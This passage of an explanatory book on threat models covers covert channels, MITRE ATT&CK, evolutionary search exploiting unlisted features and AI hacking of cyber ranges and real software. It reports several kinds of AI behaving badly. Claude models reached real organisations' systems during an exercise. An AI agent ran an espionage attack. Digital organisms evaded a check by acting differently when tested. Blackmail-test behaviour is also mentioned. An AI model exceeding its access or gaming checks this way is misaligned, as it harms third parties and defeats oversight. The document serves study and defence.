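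Forbidding the program to call on any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson thought this impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed instead that a trusted operating system block each channel individually, which requires a list of them. He believed the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", but thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. For the sake of argument, he treated his six examples as sufficient because they covered everything he had been able to think of.

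Lampson's solution also fixes the attack surface in advance, and he was unusually frank about how he chose it. His rules for blocking channels may be sound and still fail because of a channel that isn't on his list. He suggested that customers who could tolerate some leakage might limit a covert channel's capacity, which would be easier than closing it. This is often more realistic, but it also works only for channels the defender knows about.

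Listing a channel is not enough either, because a defender can still badly misjudge how dangerous it is. Lampson had named a program's effect on the machine's performance as a possible leak 23 years before Kocher's paper, and Kocher himself described timing leaks as a known risk, but people had misjudged how much information could get out that way.

### A catalogue of past attacks

Other defenders fix the attack surface by recording what attackers have done, as Howard did for his list of Windows features. The most widely used record is ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government. It lists *techniques*, such as stealing stored passwords, and groups them by *tactic*, the goal a technique serves. Companies use it to check which kinds of attack they could detect and to plan exercises in which their own staff imitate known hackers.

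According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), MITRE builds the catalogue mainly from public reports of real incidents. When a new behaviour comes to light, its analysts ask whether it differs from existing entries in its purpose, in how attackers carry it out, and in how defenders could detect or prevent it. Depending on the answers, they add a technique, add a more specific *sub-technique* under an existing one, or expand an existing entry. They also include some methods that security researchers have published but that no criminal is known to have used. But most incidents that organisations discover never become public, and MITRE updates the catalogue only twice a year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

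The first public version of MITRE's catalogue, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics, all for Windows. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics for company networks alone. Not all of this growth reflects new kinds of attack, because MITRE also extended the catalogue to Mac, Linux and cloud systems and reorganised its entries in 2020.

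One large gap was that the early catalogue, which was mainly about stealing information, had no tactic for destroying it or putting a system out of action. MITRE added one, called Impact, in 2019, citing the rise of ransomware and disk-wiping attacks. MITRE also revises existing categories. In April 2026, it split the tactic of evading defences into one for staying hidden and one for impairing the defences (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

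Strom and colleagues don't claim that the catalogue is complete. They say it isn't a checklist, and that defenders can't know in advance every way to carry out even a listed technique. They also say it focuses on adversaries from outside the organisation. This is an important limitation for defending against a misaligned AI, which may never need to break in.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides a test of how well the ATT&CK catalogue covers attackers who use AI. The researchers studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. All 13,873 actions they recorded fitted an ATT&CK category. This is weaker evidence of the catalogue's coverage than it may seem, because they had chosen accounts with enough detail to map onto it.

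The catalogue missed how the most dangerous attackers combined the actions. One espionage group set up an AI agent to carry out many stages of an attack and decide for itself what to do next. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. ATT&CK had no entry for an AI that runs an attack without human direction. The risk score is Anthropic's own, so it isn't independent evidence of how dangerous the group was. But Guru and colleagues are right about the gap, since a list of techniques doesn't show who chose them or how quickly one followed another.

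MITRE's October release has since added techniques that involve AI, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. MITRE has also moved ATLAS, its separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to monthly updates. Faster updates do not help the first organisations attacked with a new technique, though they help everyone else.

### Wrong models that people can correct

A defender of fixed surfaces can reply that every model leaves something out, and that it is better to spell out what the attacker can do so that critics can identify the false assumption. Gilmer and colleagues could criticise the bound on changes to pictures because it was written in the papers as a formula. They could also propose replacements, ranging from an attacker whose changes must be undetectable to one who can submit anything. Kocher's paper included ways to prevent the timing attack on RSA, and MITRE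 filled the gap that ransomware had exposed. Nobody could have similarly corrected the claim that a system is "robust", because it doesn't rule anything out.

This is a good argument for writing the boundary down but a weaker one for relying on it, because people can correct a threat model only if they learn it has failed. Lampson pointed out that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its output, while one that leaks data generally leaves no sign.

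Researchers can keep using a convenient threat model even when they know it is flawed. Goodfellow and two colleagues meant the bound on changes to pictures as a toy problem that was easy to measure, and hoped that solutions to it would carry over to more realistic problems. By 2018 the best solutions worked by training directly against the bound, and they seemed not to carry over. Researchers had by then written dozens of papers using the bound, partly because a precise rule makes it easy to produce comparable results.

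A false assumption may also be corrected too late. The false assumption behind the Claude break-ins was that the models had no internet access. It was explicit and very easy to correct, but Anthropic discovered the mistake only after the models had been inside other people's systems.

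## How search and adaptation find openings nobody listed

The Claude models that got into real organisations' systems were only trying to finish an exercise. An AI can find a gap in its designers' assumptions without looking for one, just by trying enough things and keeping what works.

In computer science, *search* means generating many candidate actions or designs and keeping those that score best on some goal. It works without any understanding of why a candidate scores well, and it doesn't distinguish solutions its designers had in mind from ones they overlooked.

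An *adaptive adversary* changes its approach after seeing the defence or the results of earlier attempts, which the Code Red worm could not do. A burglar who finds the back door locked and tries a window is adapting within one attempt. A burglar who fails to get in, but notices that the family is out on Fridays and comes back on a Friday, is adapting across attempts. If the owner then fits an alarm and the burglar looks for a way in that doesn't set it off, the burglar is adapting to a new defence.

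A defence that has held up against a fixed list of attacks can therefore look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences for language models, most of which had originally seemed almost perfect. Attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

### A circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an electronic circuit. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor. Layzell gave the evolutionary search only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in a vast number of ways.

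The search was an evolutionary algorithm. A computer set the switches according to a digital "genome", measured the circuit's output for two thousandths of a second, and scored it on its strength, the steadiness of its frequency and how close that frequency was to the target. It then combined and randomly altered the better genomes to make the next generation, and repeated the process. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, to give the search somewhere to start.

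Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. But when Layzell examined the circuits with an oscilloscope, he saw that some had scored well without oscillating steadily. They seemed to be amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The tracks printed on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the radio signal was steady enough to pass such a short test. Bird and Layzell inferred this from how the circuits behaved. For example, the output of many circuits rose when someone brought a hand close to the board, which fits a circuit sensitive enough to pick up faint signals.

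Other circuits depended on the laboratory in equally odd ways. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed through it as if it were another component. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Nobody had listed the computers, the oscilloscope or the soldering iron as parts of the circuit. The search algorithm could not have intended to use them, because it represented only switch settings and scores. A search can, without any intent, use things that its designer's model leaves out, as long as they exist in the real situation and using them raises the score.

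Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because whoever writes a simulation has to decide in advance which parts of the world can affect the circuit. In this sense, the simulation program defines a fixed surface. But the program may contain mistakes and runs on a real computer, and other searches have exploited both such mistakes and the computer itself.

### Winning by crashing the opponent

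*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who breed programs, robots and simulated creatures. One came from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry had evolved to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs expanded their stored version of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The rules of tic-tac-toe don't cover computer memory, so studying the game alone would not have revealed this way to win.

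An experiment by Charles Ofria shows an evolutionary search getting past a defence. Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

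Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as those in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This fix measured copying rates as they happened, while the earlier ones relied on a separate test that a fast organism could pass by copying slowly during it.

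These stories show that searches can find openings nobody listed, but not how often they do. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. The searches could also fail thousands of times with almost no consequences and got an exact score for every attempt, advantages that an intruder usually lacks. However, a capable AI, unlike evolution, can work out which changes are worth trying, so it may need far fewer attempts.

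### Tic-tac-toe on paper and in a room

Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, which players can fill in at most 362,880 orders, few enough for a computer to check them all. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a website about AI alignment and mathematics, describes a hypothetical player that must avoid the centre square. Because the game is so small, the player's designer can be certain that no other square is a near-substitute for the centre.

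Now suppose two people are playing in a room, and one cares only about being recorded as the winner. That player could distract the opponent, offer a bribe, change a mark while nobody is looking, or lie to the scorekeeper. Nobody can check every possibility, because the rules of the game don't determine what can happen in the room.

The room is a *rich domain*, meaning that it has too many irregular possibilities to search fully and nobody can prove from its known rules that a given outcome is unreachable. Having many possibilities doesn't by itself make a domain rich, since a proof can cover all of the Dolev–Yao attacker's infinitely many moves. The Texas tournament shows how easily a narrow domain can become rich. Its game was a mathematical object with simple rules, but the students ran it on computers that could crash.

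A domain may also be rich for one analyst but not for another, because a more capable analyst can search more of it. This underlies a stronger claim, called cognitive uncontainability, that people can't foresee everything a much more capable mind might do.

### Forbidding one strategy at a time

When an AI settles on a bad strategy, the obvious response is to forbid it. Suppose an AI chooses whichever option x has the highest score U(x), and that this turns out to be X, which its developers don't want. They add a penalty P(x), which is large for everything they have forbidden and zero for everything else. The AI now chooses the option with the highest value of

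U(x) − P(x)

If developers forbid a harmful option X, the AI will choose X′, the option it ranks highest among those they haven't forbidden. X′ may be very similar to X and just as bad. Arbital calls X′ the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

In Arbital's example, an AI whose goal is to make people happy plans to give them heroin. Its programmers forbid this, so it plans to give them cocaine. They forbid all the drugs they can list, and it considers developing a new one. They then forbid it to drug anyone by force, and it turns to building a separate machine to do so, and later to paying people to do it.

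The argument has three preconditions. The AI must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that when one route is closed it looks for another. The domain must be rich, because otherwise the developers could list and forbid every near equivalent of a forbidden action. And the AI's goal must fall short of what the developers value. A chess program doesn't meet this last condition, because checkmate is exactly what its programmer wants it to achieve, so nobody has to forbid its bad moves one at a time. People sometimes meet all three conditions. For example, when a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often move to a similar one that only just complies.

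The best-known case involving a machine is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University. In 1981, Lenat entered it in a national tournament for a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic ships. The rules ran to more than 100 pages. Each ship had about 50 features with roughly ten settings each, so there were around 10⁵⁰ possible designs for a single ship, and a fleet could include up to 100 different designs.

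The game's designers had modelled it mathematically and concluded that the best fleet would have about 20 huge ships, and most players brought something similar. Lenat's *EURISKO* explains that the program started from such a fleet, made random changes, simulated battles between the variants, and drew general lessons from the results to guide further changes. It arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships and its opponent lost 5, which left 81 ships against 15. After five exchanges the opponent had none. Eurisko won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

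The organisers then changed the rules. They banned repairs to damaged ships, for example, which removed most of the value of a tiny ship in Eurisko's fleet that was almost impossible to hit. They also slowed a manoeuvre in which damaged ships swapped places with fresh ones at the rear. But Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, reports that the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile. Eurisko won again in 1982.

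The word "nearest" is a little misleading here, because most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour, almost the reverse of the year before. Both fleets exploited details of the rules that bore little relation to real warfare. The rule changes worked against the tricks they targeted, but a defender who watched only for close variants of those tricks would have missed most of the new fleet.

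Eurisko is weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone. Lenat checked its work after every 12 hours or so of running, discarded rules he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won without the other. He is also the main source for the story, though the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports the 1981 win too and says the program had some help from its inventor.

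### Can an AI learn the rule behind the patches?

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot tells it not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones. A sensible robot would conclude that it shouldn't break any vases. If AI systems can generalise this way, developers may need only a few patches instead of an endless series.

Arbital's case for pessimism about this is that the concepts people use are more complicated than they seem. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers has no simple chemical description, and a few examples would not be enough to define it. This argument is less persuasive now that an AI doesn't have to learn every concept from its developers' examples. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about poisons, which already gives it a good representation of what people mean by the word.

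Someone can understand a rule without being guided by it. A tax adviser, for example, may know exactly what a law is for and still help clients get around its wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is some evidence of this. Training on scenarios like the blackmail test improved its behaviour in those scenarios much more than in unfamiliar ones, so it had not learned the general rule very well. Results from later models suggest that developers can do better by other means.

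A commenter on Arbital's article raised a different objection. He agreed that penalising bad options one by one "looks totally doomed", so he didn't expect reasonable developers to build advanced AI that way. The article's author replied that the problem would probably return in any advanced AI that ended up maximising something over a rich domain, even if nobody had written the goal down. Neither is clearly right about current systems. Developers don't usually give a language model an explicit goal and a list of penalties, but they do train it on failures they have already noticed, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

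### What repeated attempts can achieve

An AI that can run as many copies can afford attempts that nearly always fail. If each of n independent attempts has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that they all fail. If p is 0.001, or one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99.3% after 5,000.

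These figures assume that there is an opening to find. If there is a 50% chance that none exists, the chance of success is halved, to 32% after 1,000 attempts and 49.7% after 5,000, and it can never exceed 50%. After 5,000 failures, the defender can raise the probability that there is no opening from 50% to about 99.3%, but only if each attempt would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an opening that existed. An opening that only a very unusual approach would reveal could remain hidden after any number of ordinary attempts.

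The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Attempts by copies of one model aren't, because the copies share the same training and so tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. As a result, 5,000 copies may be only as effective as a much smaller number of independent attackers.

Adaptation makes later attempts better than earlier ones. A bicycle lock with three dials has 1,000 combinations. Someone who tries combinations at random, without remembering which ones have failed, has a 63% chance of opening it within 1,000 tries, while someone who keeps a list of failures is certain to open it. If the lock clicked whenever a dial was in the right position, 30 tries would always be enough. How much an adversary learns from each failure can therefore matter more than how many attempts it makes.

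Failed attempts can also give an intruder away. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the intruder out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the intruder's overall chance of success is 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%. Layzell's circuits and Eurisko's simulated fleets faced no such risk.

### One bug-hunter against an army

Defenders can search for openings too, and usually with more resources. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), explained with an invented example why this may not be enough. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian's job is to find the bugs in its software before Paddy does. The software has 1,000,000 bugs, and it takes an average of 1,000,000,000 hours of testing to come across any particular one. Paddy has a day job and can test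 for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10,000,000 hours a year. The number of bugs each finds in a year is

Paddy: 1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1

Brian: 1,000,000 × 10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10,000

Anderson wrote that Brian finds 100,000 bugs and so has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but finding that many would take 100,000,000 hours of testing. On the hours Anderson gave, the chance is 1%. He also wrote that Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years, but the chance by then is still only about 10%, and Paddy will have found about nine more bugs. These mistakes made Brian look more effective than he is, so correcting them strengthens the argument that Brian will almost certainly miss a bug Paddy knows about, even though Brian does 10,000 times as much work.

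An attacker has the advantage because he needs only one bug that the defender has missed, while the defender needs to find every bug the attacker might. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* draws a similar contrast between a bridge builder, who needs a design that stands up, and a security engineer, who needs one that defeats every attack an opponent can think of. Arbital argues that a powerful AI tests a design in much the same way even if it isn't hostile, because it too will find whatever option scores best, including options its designers never considered.

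Anderson considered three ways Brian, the defender, might overcome this disadvantage. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but Paddy could make up for that by recruiting 100 helpers. Second, a single fix might remove many of the dangerous bugs at once, for example if half of them are of one type that a better compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) could prevent. Third, the developers might make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers could find all its bugs. The last two are more promising against a tireless adversary because they don't depend on winning a race to find bugs one at a time.

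The example also assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find and that people find them at random. Anderson's later book, *Security Engineering*, describes the debate over whether this is realistic. Eric Rescorla argued that it is close enough to reality that removing one bug does little to stop an attacker from finding another. But in 2006, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that the rate at which people reported new vulnerabilities in the core of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, had fallen over six years, as one would expect if the supply were running down. Anderson concluded that software can improve with age in the right circumstances. It is less likely to improve if developers keep adding to it, since new code brings new bugs.

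AI lets defenders do far more searching. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that, six weeks after it launched its Mythos model, researchers and partners had found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects. That is more than twice what Brian finds in a year, though spread over many programs. Even old programs can have undiscovered flaws. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, written by the people who ran the search, describes a flaw that went unnoticed for more than 15 years in a widely used encryption library.

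*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that such tools help defenders even more than attackers, because a defender who finds a flaw can fix it permanently. Anderson's example leaves out this advantage, which is real but depends on someone writing the fix and on users installing it. Anderson joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that it would start ignoring them. Defenders also search only what they think to examine. Anthropic could have checked every line of its test software for bugs and still missed that the machines running it were connected to the internet.

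## Software, networks and cryptography

Most of the public evidence that AI can find openings nobody had listed concerns software, where there is a great deal of code to search. Manadhata and colleagues could not fully measure the attack surface of even a mail server with about 33,000 lines of code. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers, has tens of millions of lines.

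Most programs include components that other people wrote, such as free libraries for handling encryption or images. This saves work, and a popular library is often better than anything one company could write itself. But a flaw in the library becomes a flaw in every program that relies on it, and the programs' owners often don't know which libraries they are running.

An attacker with stolen credentials (the passwords and digital keys used to prove identity) can enter a system without exploiting any flaw in it. Companies now issue credentials to programs as well as to staff, and copies collect in settings files, logs and old messages. An AI agent needs some credentials to do its job and may come across others in what it reads.

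Many systems are also hard to update. A hospital scanner may depend on software whose supplier has gone out of business, and a factory may only be able to stop its machinery for maintenance once a year. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that "for decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*).

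### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced AI models can hack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. By December, two OpenAI models had completed a much harder range.

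The newer range, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models received only that objective.

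| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has one run fewer because an infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds.

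The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. This is a problem for defenders who rely on a catalogue of past techniques, because the models were devising new ones.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company in two ways. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff to notice an intrusion and respond, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. But the range also had no real users and none of the neglected equipment that many companies own, either of which might have offered a quicker way in.

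AISI had meant the models to break into the network's outer machines first, but a mistake in the setup let them reach internal services directly. Specialists had designed and reviewed this network to see what an attacker could find in it, yet it had an opening they had not listed.

### What a larger budget buys

Language models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and longer attempts use more of them. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model's results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Failure with one token budget is therefore weak evidence that the same model would fail with a larger one.

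AISI estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes on a narrow set of cyber tasks. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models can be compared, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what the best models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times that limit.

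Even under the cap, progress has been faster than AISI expected. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

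More computing doesn't make up for every weakness in a model, though, and better models need less of it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at about 40% of its predecessor's cost.

### From suspected flaws to repaired ones

The best public record of AI searching real software for flaws comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and developers of open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) access to its Mythos models to find and fix flaws in their own programs. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself and reports what it finds to their maintainers, who are often volunteers.

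The models' ability to find flaws is no longer in much doubt. On CyberGym, an academic test of it, language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Far fewer of the flaws they find end up repaired. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software up to 2 November:

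| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates reported by the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

A candidate is a crash or suspected flaw that a model has reported but no one has checked. The 23,000 flaws that Anthropic announced in May were also candidates. The table's rows are not a strict sequence, because 3,225 of the reported flaws went straight to maintainers without outside review.

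*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critique by the security firm VulnCheck, counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public record that lists flaws individually. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates to its total but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which is unfair because most of them had never reached a maintainer. Of the roughly 5,000 that had, VulnCheck's count puts the share fixed at 4% and Anthropic's puts it at 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair flaws in their own products without entering them in the ledger. The project has therefore done more good than the ledger shows, but on either count most of the flaws reported to open-source maintainers remain open.

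Estimates of how many of the findings are real also differ. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. But Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes a much worse result at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, found that 19 of the 34 reports examined weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

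Differing definitions may explain some of this gap. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if a reviewing firm considers the bug real, even if someone had already reported it or it falls outside the threat model of the program's maintainers. A maintainer who assumes that attackers can't supply a certain file has no reason to call a crash caused by that file a vulnerability. One program is also a small sample, but 19 rejections out of 34 still means a lot of wasted work for whoever checks the reports.

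In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). The ledger partly answers this objection by including a digital fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can compare with the details once Anthropic publishes them. A match proves that Anthropic didn't alter the finding after recording its fingerprint, but not that the flaw was serious.

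### More known flaws or more flaws?

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and attributes the volume to language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

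These figures measure what people know about software. They can rise while the attack surface, which includes entry points with no known flaws, stays the same or shrinks. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which its developers know 50. If an AI finds another 450 and the developers fix 400, the number of recorded flaws rises from 50 to 500, but the number an attacker could use falls from 1,000 to 600.

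The overlap between separate searches gives a rough idea of how many flaws are left. If two independent searchers find n₁ and n₂ flaws in a program, and m of these are the same, the total is about

n₁ × n₂ / m

If two searchers each find 100 flaws and have 50 in common, the second has found half of what the first did, and so has probably found about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of 200. If they have only one in common, the estimate is 10,000.

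More than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's ledger (1,654 of 7,349) are duplicates, and Anthropic marked nearly all of them as duplicates between September and November. This may be an early but weak sign that searchers are running out of flaws that current methods can find. The evidence is weak because similar models share blind spots, which makes the number of remaining flaws look smaller than it is.

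Attackers use only about 1.4% of known vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck, much the same share as before the surge. But a steady share would still mean that the number of exploited flaws had roughly doubled, from 700 out of 50,000 to 1,400 out of 100,000. In early November, UK officials said that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That is hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's figure, and both leave out attacks that nobody has noticed. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 publicly registered vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

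### An assumption about ciphers

Cryptographers' threat models often assume that the attacker can't break the cipher, as Dolev and Yao's did. For much of the cryptography on the internet, nobody has proved this. That cryptography relies on mathematical operations that are easy to do but seem infeasible to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two enormous prime numbers almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. People trust that such problems are hard because many experts have tried to solve them and failed.

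That record of failure became less reassuring on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but any threat model that had treated the ciphers as unbreakable now needed review.

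The statement names no algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't judge how far the weaknesses extend. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a set of newer ciphers that rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent.

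The US government has been less consistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two official notices from 2 December. In one, three agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) reported no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both can be true, since a spy agency must protect some secrets for decades. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). There is therefore good evidence that the weaknesses exist but little public evidence of how serious they are.

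A weak cipher is an extreme case of a flaw in a shared component. Changing a few lines can repair a faulty program, but if a cipher's mathematics is weak, people have to replace the cipher in every program and device that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Moving to a new cipher doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

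Newer cryptographic schemes can have weaknesses too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature scheme. The finding affected no system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that this was the ideal time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is now choosing new ones. He added that this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on at once, since there would be nothing to switch to.

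Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings. This guards against theft, but it can't stop others from making the same discovery, as the two companies did independently. Both companies are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

### Finding a flaw first and fixing it first

A defender who uses the best available model can search for flaws before most attackers do. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Defenders with the newest closed models have a head start over attackers who rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. The gap had been six to ten months for models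 released between January and September 2025.

Repairs can easily use up a lead of that length. Someone has to confirm the flaw and write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and then every user has to install it. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws and described human checking as its bottleneck. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, a news report on Glasswing, people who discover flaws usually keep them private for about 90 days to give maintainers time. Organisations then typically take three months to patch even flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to research by Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Together, these delays come to about six months. Though the comparison is rough, it suggests that some defenders would lose their head start before they had finished patching.

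Installing updates quickly is also risky, because an update can stop a working system. During a run of large technology outages in November 2026, the NSA's systems went down, and the US director of national intelligence blamed the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that officials and companies saw no evidence that a cyberattack caused the outages or that they were linked. A hospital may be sensible to wait a week while it tests an update, even though this leaves a known flaw open.

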